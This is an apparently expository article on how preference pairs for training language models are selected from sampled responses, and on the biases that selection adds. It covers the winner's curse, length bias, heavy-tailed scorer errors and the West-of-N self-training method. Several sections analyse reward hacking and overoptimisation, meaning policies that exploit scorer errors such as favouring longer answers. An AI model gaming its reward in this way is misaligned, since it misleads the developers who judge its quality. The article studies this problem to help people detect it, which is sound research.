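# Preference pairs selected from sampled responses as training data, and the bias that selection adds

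## How preference pairs are selected from sampled responses, and where bias enters

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions the way a person would want. Developers address this with further training, much of which uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which (the chosen response) counts as better than the other (the rejected response). At first people read both responses and picked the better one. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers now often use software instead. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a program scores the answers and pairs a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one for the training data.

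Sampling more responses widens the gap between the best and the worst, so the contrast within each pair should get clearer. But pairs are selected by score, and things other than quality also affect the score. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses therefore differ in those things as well as in quality, and a model trained on them can learn both. Selection bias here means any systematic difference between the selected responses and the sampled ones other than a difference in quality.

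The policy is the language model that writes the responses, and it is usually also the model being trained. The scorer is whatever ranks or filters those responses. It is often a reward model, which gives each response a number meant to predict which response people would prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can be a verifier, which automatically compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. The scorer can also be a second language model acting as a judge.

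### From one prompt to a pair

At each step, a policy assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which the policy writes four responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

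Best-of-N selection draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, here the 0.7. Some services just show the user that response and do no training with it. A preference pair also needs a rejected response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes two common ways to choose one. One takes the lowest scorer, which gives the best-versus-worst pair (0.7, 0.2), and the other picks any of the remaining responses at random. With N = 2, only one response remains, so both rules reduce to an ordinary comparison. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional recipe as pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored, often out of five, using on-policy samples, which come from the model being trained.

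A rule for selecting responses can also select among prompts. Lambert's full example has five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives five training items. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall also gives five items, but two belong to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. If low scores go with difficult prompts, the second rule makes the training set easier.

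### Three ways to train on the result

One use of the pairs is to train a reward model. The standard method starts from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons: the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their underlying strengths. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

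$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If both responses get the same score, the probability is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the pair contributes 0.13.

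Training on the pair in this way keeps both texts and their order. It discards the original scores, so a pair that the scorer separated by 0.5 counts the same as one separated by 0.01. It also discards the N − 2 responses in between. The loss has no term for quality, so learning any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses will lower it.

Rejection-sampled fine-tuning is simpler. The developer discards every response that the scorer does not accept and trains the policy to reproduce the rest, raising the probability of each word as if a person had written them as model answers. The policy therefore gets no information about what was wrong with the rejected responses or which parts of an accepted response earned the score. It is trained to reproduce a digression or a lucky guess in an accepted response as much as the correct step next to it. Developers often use this method as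 a warm-up, a round of supervised training that prepares a model for reinforcement learning.

To test whether selecting high-scoring responses helps, Lambert suggests training a second copy of the policy on responses picked at random from the same pool. If the copy trained on high-scoring responses does no better, the scorer or the samples carried no useful signal. The comparison is useful because fine-tuning a model on its own samples changes it somewhat even without selection.

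Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its starting point is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the policy should earn a high average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under that arrangement has a known form: each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward through the policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes it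 than the reference model does. Since the Bradley–Terry loss contains only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. $h_\theta(x,y)$ is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive when the policy's is higher. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model.

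Each DPO training step on a pair pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down, and pushes harder when the policy currently ranks them in the wrong order. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO uses the rejected response, so bias in how the developer selects rejected responses matters as much as bias in how they select chosen ones. Like the reward-model loss, the DPO loss ignores the size of the score gap and all the middle responses. Because it depends only on the difference between the two responses, the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

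### The winner's curse

Each score can be treated as true quality plus an error. A response can score highest because it is good or because its error is large and favourable, and usually both contribute, so choosing the top-scored response partly selects for favourable error. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the term to best-of-N.

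Ordinary noise in the scorer is enough to cause this bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In an example of theirs quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an unbiased error of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so picking the option with the highest estimate means overestimating its value by that amount on average, even though each estimate was unbiased before the selection.

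Selecting the best and worst responses as a pair biases both scores. The chosen response's score is probably too high and the rejected response's score is probably too low, so the gap between their scores overstates the gap in quality.

How serious this is depends on the kind of error. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, a response's expected quality is a fixed fraction of its score, with both measured from their averages. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. Selecting for high scores therefore improves quality by less than the scores indicate, but stronger selection still improves it further.

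In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they selected responses more strongly by the smaller models' scores, those scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Independent normal noise cannot produce a fall, so they attributed it mainly to responses moving outside the range in which the smaller models had learned what to reward, and gave answer length as an example.

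Khalaf and colleagues later proved that under best-of-N, given some regularity conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once, so there is a single best N to look for. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, multiplies that square root by about 1.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported the same rise and fall in quality, measured by GPT-4-judged win rates, for DPO and related methods, even though they use no separate reward model.

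Selecting responses by score can still be unreliable, even with better reward models. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested best-of-32 selection with 14 scorers, one of them a simple length baseline, on five benchmarks whose answers a program can check. In 30 of the 70 combinations, picking the top-scored answer did worse than ignoring the scores and always returning the sample at one fixed position, such as the ninth. The comparison favored the fixed-position rule because it used whichever of the 32 positions turned out best in hindsight. Even so, a scorer that cannot beat that rule adds very little as a selector.

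### A worked example with length

When an error follows a visible property of the response rather than being random, a model trained on the pairs can learn it. Length is the standard example, and a small calculation shows how selection affects it.

Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt vary in true quality $Q$ and in length $L$. Measure both in standard deviations from their average, and let each follow a standard normal distribution independently of the other, so that long responses are on the whole no better and no worse than short ones. The scorer gives

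$$S = Q + 0.5\,L$$

The score's variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118. Its correlation with quality is therefore 1/1.118 = 0.894, and its correlation with length is 0.5/1.118 = 0.447.

When N = 2, the chosen response is the one with the higher score. For two normal variables with correlation $\rho$, two samples rank in the same order on both with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The chosen response therefore has the higher quality in 85.2% of pairs and is the longer one in 64.8%.

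The largest and smallest of N = 16 normal draws lie on average 3.53 standard deviations apart, so the chosen response outscores the rejected one by an average of 3.53 × 1.118 = 3.95 points. Each point of score difference corresponds on average to a difference of 1/1.25 = 0.8 in quality and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 in length. (Length enters the score at half weight, so the two together make up the full point: 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.) The chosen response therefore leads on average by 3.16 in quality and 1.58 in length.

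Responses with the same score still vary around those averages, with a variance of 0.2 in quality and 0.8 in length. For the difference between two responses, these variances double to 0.4 and 1.6, giving standard deviations of 0.63 and 1.26. The average quality lead is five standard deviations above zero, so the chosen response is almost never the worse one. The average length lead is 1.25 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen response is longer with probability 89%. The score gap varies between batches of 16, but averaging over that variation changes the 89% by less than a percentage point and leaves the probability that the chosen response is better above 99.9%. The same steps give the other rows below.

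| Samples (N) | Average quality lead | Chosen is truly better | Average length lead | Chosen is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 85% | 0.5 | 65% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 99% | 1.0 | 78% |
| 16 | 3.2 | over 99.9% | 1.6 | 89% |
| 64 | 4.2 | over 99.9% | 2.1 | 95% |

Label accuracy, the usual measure of data quality, rises with each row of the table, but most of the gain comes by five samples. Going from 5 to 16 samples raises label accuracy by only about one percentage point, while the accuracy of a rule that predicts the label from length alone rises by about eleven points. Selection has made length a strong predictor of the label, even though length is unrelated to quality in the policy's ordinary responses.

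Even a very good learner will pick up the length cue, because the labels here follow $S$ exactly and the reward model that predicts them best reproduces $S$, including the half a point per unit of length. A weaker learner may rely on length even more than the scorer did, because length is much easier to detect in a text than quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives some support for this, since smaller models in its experiments extrapolated more strongly along simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not fix the over-optimisation in those experiments and may have made it worse.

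### When the scorer's errors have heavy tails

The example assumed that quality and error are both normally distributed. The tails of a normal distribution thin out very fast, so a very high score most likely comes from a fairly good response with a fairly favourable error. The tails of a heavy-tailed distribution thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge values are rare but do occur. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error on an ordinary response.

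*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a response's score as its quality plus an independent error, and considers only responses that score above a threshold. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of these responses returns to the average for all responses as the threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently light and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without bound. Raising N in best-of-N acts much like raising the threshold.

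The effect on preference pairs depends on which tail of the scoring error is heavy. If huge errors occur in both directions, then at large N the chosen and rejected responses are both ordinary ones with extreme scores, and the label is close to random. If huge errors occur only upwards, the chosen response is still no better than the policy's average, but the rejected response is truly bad, so the label is almost always correct. Training on these pairs still teaches the model what to avoid. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning keeps only the chosen response, so it draws N samples per prompt and ends up with one no better than a random sample.

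Heavy tails also make the top score rise faster as more responses are sampled. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds in which the expected top score among N samples grows like $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for normal-like tails and less than 1 for heavy ones. Going from 16 samples to 256 doubles $\log N$, which multiplies the growth term by about 1.4 when $\theta = 2$ and by 4 when $\theta = 0.5$. An unusually steep rise in top scores is thus a warning sign of heavy tails, and checking for it requires no labels.

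There is only modest direct evidence on whether real reward models behave this way. Kwa and colleagues had one medium-sized reward model score 16,000 responses from a chat model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They take this as a sign that the reward model's errors are light-tailed too. However, their reassuring result also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they think this is probably not the case.

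That second worry looks like the more practical one, because dependence can do the damage even when every distribution is normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a race between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one. Suppose correct answers score higher on average by $\mu_c - \mu_w$, but the scores of wrong answers spread more widely, with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ against $\sigma_c$. With few samples the averages decide the race and selection helps. With many samples the spread decides it, and a wrong answer wins. The crossover comes at roughly

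$$n^\star = e^{\,d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If correct answers lead by one point, the estimate is about 7 samples when the standard deviations differ by half a point and about 3,000 when they differ by a quarter of a point. The estimate is rough, especially at the low end, but it shows that small differences in spread matter a lot. The condition also occurs in real data. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, and found that correct answers had higher average scores while wrong answers often had the larger variance.

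### Rare responses, missing comparisons and repeated rounds

Besides scorer error and side features, rare responses can also introduce bias into selected pairs. This bias depends more on the policy than on the scorer's typical accuracy. If a response has probability $p$ and outscores everything else, best-of-N returns it whenever it appears at least once, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For small $p$, this is close to $Np$, so best-of-16 makes such a response almost sixteen times as common among the chosen responses as in the policy's ordinary output.

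*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of selection exactly in a toy model. A policy has five possible outputs, and the rarest, with probability 0.5%, is a bad one that the scorer overrates. Average true reward is 0.31 without selection. As selection gets stronger, the average rises to about 0.68, because selection at first mostly favors better outputs, and then falls towards 0.10, the bad output's true reward. By the formula above, the bad output appears in 8% of batches of 16 and in 99% of batches of 1,000. Someone who checked the policy by reading 100 ordinary samples would more likely than not miss it.

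In a second version of the model, the scorer overrates an output that already makes up half of what the policy writes, so selection does harm even at small N. This is less dangerous in practice because a developer would notice it early. Errors on rare responses stay hidden until N is large enough to sample those responses, and by then they are in the training data as examples to imitate. Rare responses can also be valuable. On a hard maths problem, the one sample in a hundred that passes the verifier may contain the only correct solution, or it may have reached the right answer by luck through faulty reasoning.

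Selection can add bias in two other ways, even when every score is correct. First, pairing only the best and worst responses leaves out comparisons between middling ones, and leaves out more of them as the number of responses sampled per prompt grows. A reward model trained on these pairs can become very good at distinguishing excellent responses from terrible ones but get little training on closer comparisons. Second, when a developer trains on the selected pairs, samples from the updated policy and selects again, the new pairs come from responses that the previous round of selection has already shifted.

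## West-of-N: training a reward model on the best and worst of 64 samples

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on best-versus-worst pairs in *West-of-N*, and they believe they were the first to do so. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". Around the same time, other groups were building the same kind of pair for DPO instead.

Human comparisons are expensive, and they usually concern responses that some other model wrote. In reinforcement learning, a reward model has to score the current policy's responses, which may look quite different. Pace and colleagues wanted on-policy pairs without paying for human labels, so they turned to self-training, a technique that dates from the 1960s. A model trained on a small labelled dataset labels a larger unlabelled one, and a new model then trains on both. The danger is that the first model's mistakes become the second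 model's training data, so the usual precaution is to keep only the labels the first model is confident about. West-of-N goes further and searches for pairs that the model can label confidently, since 64 samples will probably include such a pair even if the first two are too close to call.

### From 64 samples to a training set

The procedure starts with a base preference model trained on whatever labelled pairs are available. In the main experiments, this model takes two responses together and outputs "A" or "B". Such a model tends to be more accurate than one that scores each response separately, because its preferences do not have to fit on a single scale. But it cannot score 64 responses individually and sort them, and comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

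Pace and colleagues run a knockout tournament instead. They compare the 64 responses in 32 random pairs, then compare winners with winners and losers with losers until one overall winner and one overall loser remain. This takes 94 comparisons in total. The result is approximate because one wrong judgment in any round can eliminate the best response.

The overall winner and loser become the chosen and rejected responses. An optional filter then drops some pairs based on either the base model's confidence that the winner is better or the policy's likelihood of generating the two responses. The likelihood measure removes odd texts that the policy rarely produces. Performance on validation data determines the cut-off. Finally, a new reward model is trained on equal numbers of original pairs and West-of-N pairs. This model scores responses individually because reinforcement learning requires a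 score for each one.

### The experiments

Pace and colleagues used three datasets. Reddit TL;DR contains 64,000 pairs of model-written summaries of Reddit posts, with human judgements of which is better. Anthropic HH has 170,000 pairs of chatbot responses that people compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by GPT-4. The policy and reward model were both versions of T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) for the first two datasets and of Gemma 2B for UltraFeedback.

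In the experiments on human data, the base model was trained on half of the pairs. Only the prompts were used from the other half, and the policy generated 64 new responses to each. This split allows a direct comparison with a reward model trained on all the human pairs.

The evaluation mainly measured accuracy and best-of-64 win rate. Accuracy is the share of held-out human preference pairs that the reward model ranks as people did. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the reward model's pick from 64 samples to a single ordinary sample. For the figures below, the judge was a smaller model trained on the human test pairs, so no reward model graded its own choices. The TL;DR results follow.

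| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus plain self-training (N = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Each win rate is an average over 1,000 prompts, so its standard error is about one point. The rise from 85.2% to 90.4% is well outside the noise, but the rise to 87.0% for best-versus-random pairs may not be. The differences in accuracy are small, and the table gives no error bars for them.

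The base model that labelled the pairs, which compares two responses at once, scored 72.5% on TL;DR. The new reward model matched this accuracy but did not exceed it. It is still useful because it can score a single response, which the base model cannot do. But its gain looks more like learning from a more accurate model than like self-improvement. Pace and colleagues also found larger gains with a pairwise base model than with one that scores each response separately.

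Adding West-of-N pairs worked about as well as adding the same number of human pairs, and sometimes better. West-of-N pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points, while earlier work on summaries had found that doubling the human data adds about one point. The authors attribute this to the human pairs being off-policy, but the comparison changes both who wrote the responses and who labelled them. On-policy responses cannot be sufficient on their own, since plain self-training also used them and did not help. The quality of the base model also matters. Gains were smaller on the helpfulness half of Anthropic HH, where the base model's accuracy was only 66.9%.

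### Why two samples hurt and 64 help

With N = 2, there is nothing to select, so the base model has to label every pair, including those that are nearly tied. If it is right 72.5% of the time, 27.5% of the new labels are wrong. In an even mix with human data, these wrong labels make up about 14% of the training set.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests how much damage that level of noise can do. It swapped chosen and rejected responses at random in Anthropic HH. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap in a reward model with 86 million parameters; in a model with 2 billion, the same drop took 33%. Accuracy did not track the score gap, so noise can do considerable damage before it shows up in accuracy, the usual measure. Scores also followed length more closely as the noise increased. The correlation rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped,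 when the data held no information about preference.

A larger N makes the labels more accurate. Suppose quality and the base model's judgement both follow normal distributions, as in the earlier length example. A base model that ranks 72.5% of random pairs correctly then has a correlation of 0.65 with quality, and the samples it judges best and worst out of 64 would be in the right order more than 99% of the time. Pace and colleagues checked the labels by having GPT-4 judge the pairs. GPT-4's agreement with the labels rose with N and eventually exceeded its agreement with the human labels people were most confident about.

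Cleaner labels cannot fully explain the results. By the same calculation, best-versus-random pairs at N = 64 (the third row of the table) would be correct about 89% of the time, far more often than pairs from plain self-training, yet they produced the least accurate reward model of the four. The kind of comparison must also matter. The chosen response in a best-versus-random pair is always exceptional, so the reward model mostly learns what sets exceptional responses apart. That may help it find an exceptional response among 64 samples but do little for its ability to rank two ordinary summaries. Pukdee and colleagues, whose analysis assumes a scorer that never errs, also found that a larger N helps when pairs are few, so the benefit does not come only from removing wrong labels.

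The two measures in the table can diverge because accuracy on human pairs covers responses that the policy would rarely write. A reward model can improve on those responses while getting worse on the ones the policy does write, or the reverse. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one to use for best-of-N, whatever the policy, but this result requires the model to be correct on every possible pair.

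*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar gap in a larger comparison. Eight strong reward models, all classed as on-policy, scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. The policies trained against them by reinforcement learning scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the highest-scoring policy was trained against the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. This supports Pace and colleagues' decision to give best-of-64 results more weight than accuracy.

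### A guarantee that search can undermine

*West-of-N* also contains a theorem about label quality. Let $P_\theta(y \succ y')$ be the base model's probability that response $y$ beats $y'$ on a given prompt, and let $P^*(y \succ y')$ be the true probability. If the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair, then as N grows without limit, the probability that the best-versus-worst pair has the correct label is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

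The proof is short. Let $(a, b)$ be the pair that the search returns when N is so large that the samples include every response the policy can write. For any other pair $(y, y')$,

$$P^*(a \succ b) \;\ge\; P_\theta(a \succ b) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(y \succ y') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P^*(y \succ y') - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the bound on the base model's error. The middle step holds because the search returned the pair with the highest $P_\theta$. Finally, we take $(y, y')$ to be a pair whose order is certain, so that $P^*(y \succ y') = 1$.

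That last step assumes that the policy can write such a pair. This is reasonable for many prompts, since a language model occasionally produces nonsense, but it may fail on questions of taste. If only 90% of people agree on the clearest pair available, the guarantee falls to $0.9 - 2\varepsilon$.

Even when there is a pair whose preference is certain, the guarantee is weak at realistic error levels. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the guaranteed share of correct labels is only 60%, below the base model's 72.5% accuracy on ordinary human pairs. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it falls to 50%, the same as random labeling. The guarantee also applies only in the limit, so it does not explain why 64 samples work better than two.

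The bigger problem is the requirement that the error stay below $\varepsilon$ on *every* pair, which good average accuracy does not establish. Suppose a base model makes a severe and confident mistake on one pair in a thousand. Since 64 responses form 2,016 pairs, a pool contains about two such mistakes on average, and the search favors the pairs on which the base model is most confident. If the base model assigns 99% probability to a preference whose true probability is 30%, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.69 and the guarantee drops below zero. In effect, the theorem's guarantee of good labels depends on assuming that the winner's curse is mild.

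### Signs of reward hacking, and the repeated version

Pace and colleagues knew that a large N could exploit errors in the base model. They looked for a point where more samples made the results worse and found none up to N = 64, where both the gains and the label accuracy were still rising.

This is good evidence against errors on common responses, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. A response that the policy writes once in 10,000 samples appears in fewer than 1% of pools of 64, which is too few to affect an average. Pace and colleagues found that the selected responses became less likely under the policy as N grew, though still orders of magnitude more likely than the responses in the human data. Removing the least likely pairs gave reward models that made better best-of-64 choices. That suggests the unusual responses did some harm, even at an N where the overall trend was still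 upward.

West-of-N also repeated the whole procedure on TL;DR. After reinforcement learning, it drew new samples from the updated policy, used the latest reward model to pick the best and worst of them, and again mixed these pairs equally with human pairs. The gain in accuracy on human pairs shrank, while the quality of best-of-64 choices kept improving.

Pace and colleagues think each round fits the reward model more closely to the responses it will have to score. The judge was a separate model, so the rise in win rate is unlikely to come only from errors in the reward model. Still, a judge and a reward model trained on the same kind of human data can share a weakness, such as scoring longer summaries too highly, and the win rate would then rise without a matching rise in quality. Pace and colleagues suspected that the GPT-4 evaluation might favour another method in their comparison because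 that method scored so well. Agreement with human pairs fell while agreement with a model judge rose, and only fresh human ratings of the latest policy's responses could settle whether those responses had improved.

### Later work on self-labelled pairs

Most later studies of self-trained reward models label existing responses rather than search among 64 new ones, so they test West-of-N's self-training more than its search.

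He, Wang and colleagues (2024) mostly agree with Pace and colleagues on the value of confident labels. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, they kept only labels with at least 80% confidence and ran three rounds. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, given human labels for one-sixteenth of the data, rose from 68.8% to 84.2% on the original RewardBench, with most of the gain in the first round. The same model reached 86.2% with human labels for all the data.

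In the same experiments, self-training may have strengthened a side feature. PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, trained only on its own labels. Its average rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its score on the benchmark's harder chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. He and colleagues saw a smaller conflict of this kind in a 2-billion-parameter model and attributed it to length, because the ordinary chat questions favour longer answers and the harder ones favour simpler ones. If that also explains PairRM's drop, self-training made it rely more on length. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on both kinds of question.

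Clear-cut pairs also seem to lose their value. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) started with 15% of the human labels and gained 7.9 points of accuracy on average. Their second round, which added more pairs with an obvious winner, helped least and in one case lowered accuracy. Switching to closer pairs in the third round brought further gains. This is relevant to West-of-N because the best and worst of 64 samples make about as clear-cut a pair as one can get. However, closer pairs are the ones a model is most likely to mislabel. Huang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that confident labels are right more than half the time in every round, and leaves open how to tell when that stops being true.

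Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree more about how much human checking self-training needs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of cleaning public preference pairs, many of which already had synthetic labels. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 point, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on their starting model. They later filtered millions of pairs automatically, but one of the filters was a reward model trained only on human-verified data. They suspect that their language-model judges were not good enough, so the 0.1-point gain may not hold for newer judges. Even so, their result fits the design of West-of-N, in which human pairs trained the base model and made up half of the final mix.

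Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, reach a more optimistic conclusion without human labels. Their reward model writes a critique before it picks a winner. It produces eight verdicts for each pair, and the training label combines these with the labels from earlier rounds. If the combined result is a tie, the pair gets no label. Training also rewards critiques that resemble the others written for the same pair. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for the same reinforcement learning on human labels. The margin for a 4-billion-parameter model was 1.2 points.

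That comparison unfairly favors the self-made labels, because the run on human labels did not have the extra reward for critiques. Without that reward, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% with self-made labels, slightly below human labels, and the smaller model scored 70.3%, slightly above, so the two kinds of label performed about equally. Labelling by simple majority vote did worse than human labels on average at both sizes, and on one benchmark it lowered the larger model's score from 78.8% to 74.2%. Liang and colleagues warn that labels tied this closely to the model being trained make reward hacking more likely.

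Two other 2026 studies found problems that pairwise accuracy does not reveal. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained a reward model for music on model-made labels and then on real preferences. During the first stage, the model's accuracy on real data changed little, but it became badly overconfident on that data. Label smoothing, which replaces a target of complete certainty with a slightly lower one, raised the final accuracy on musical quality from 75.2% to 77.8%. Such overconfidence is a particular risk for methods with a fixed confidence threshold, such as He and colleagues' 80%. The West-of-N filter keeps a top share of the pairs, so only their order has to be right.

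Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, studied reward models for individual users and labelled single responses as good or bad instead of labelling pairs. Adding this self-labelled data in the simplest way lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users in the training data. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt fit the data as well as scores of 1 and 0 on another. No single threshold can then separate good responses from bad on both prompts, because the bad response to the first scores higher than the good response to the second. Once Xu and colleagues trained the model to keep the average score of each labelled pair near zero, the same kind of self-labelled data raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. West-of-N avoids this problem because its two responses always answer the same prompt.

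They also tested how much the source of the unlabelled responses matters. Self-training added 3.2 points when these responses came from the same models as the labelled pairs. The gain shrank steadily as the share from other models grew, falling to 0.7 points when all of them came from other models. The setting differs from that of Pace and colleagues, but the result supports their claim that synthetic pairs help most when the responses resemble those the reward model will later score.

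## What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs as N grows

Pace and colleagues found that their reward models kept improving as N rose to 64. In their experiments, a larger N both made the labels more accurate and changed which responses were paired. Pukdee and colleagues isolate the second effect by assuming that the selector always picks the truly best of the N responses, so no label is wrong and any distortion must come from the choice of pairs. They ask what scores Bradley–Terry training produces on such data, and how many pairs it needs to do so.

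### How often each response comes out best

For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives response $y$. Pukdee and colleagues call this the base distribution. The score quantile $F(y)$ is the probability that a single random response is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it is strictly worse. We assume that no two responses tie in quality, so these differ only by the probability of drawing $y$ itself: $F(y) - F^-(y) = p(y)$.

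For $y$ to be the best of N samples, all N must be no better than $y$, and at least one must be $y$. The samples are independent, so the first condition holds with probability $F(y)^N$. That figure includes the cases in which every sample is strictly worse than $y$, which have probability $F^-(y)^N$ and have to come off:

$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The same argument from the other end gives the probability that $y$ is the worst of N, which is $(1-F^-(y))^N - (1-F(y))^N$.

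### The learned score is a log ratio

The cleanest case is one that developers rarely use. The chosen response is the best of N, and the rejected one is a fresh sample from the policy instead of one of the N − 1 losers. (If the fresh sample repeats the chosen response, the pair goes in the bin.)

Consider two responses $a$ and $b$. The data contain $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with a frequency proportional to $P_{\text{best}}(a)\,p(b)$, and the reverse with a frequency proportional to $P_{\text{best}}(b)\,p(a)$. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training sets the difference between two scores to the logarithm of these odds. The score of each response is therefore

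$$r(y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{p(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, had already proved the general version. Whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, a Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly, and its score is the log ratio of their distributions. With best-of-N data, the score measures how many times more likely a response becomes after selection.

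This score ranks responses correctly. The difference of two N-th powers factorises as

$$F^N - (F^-)^N = (F - F^-)\left(F^{N-1} + F^{N-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{N-1}\right)$$

and the first factor is $p(y)$, which cancels against the denominator of the log ratio. Only the sum remains. A better response has a higher $F$ and a higher $F^-$, so its sum is larger, and so is its score. The argument works for every N from 2 upwards.

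### An example with four responses

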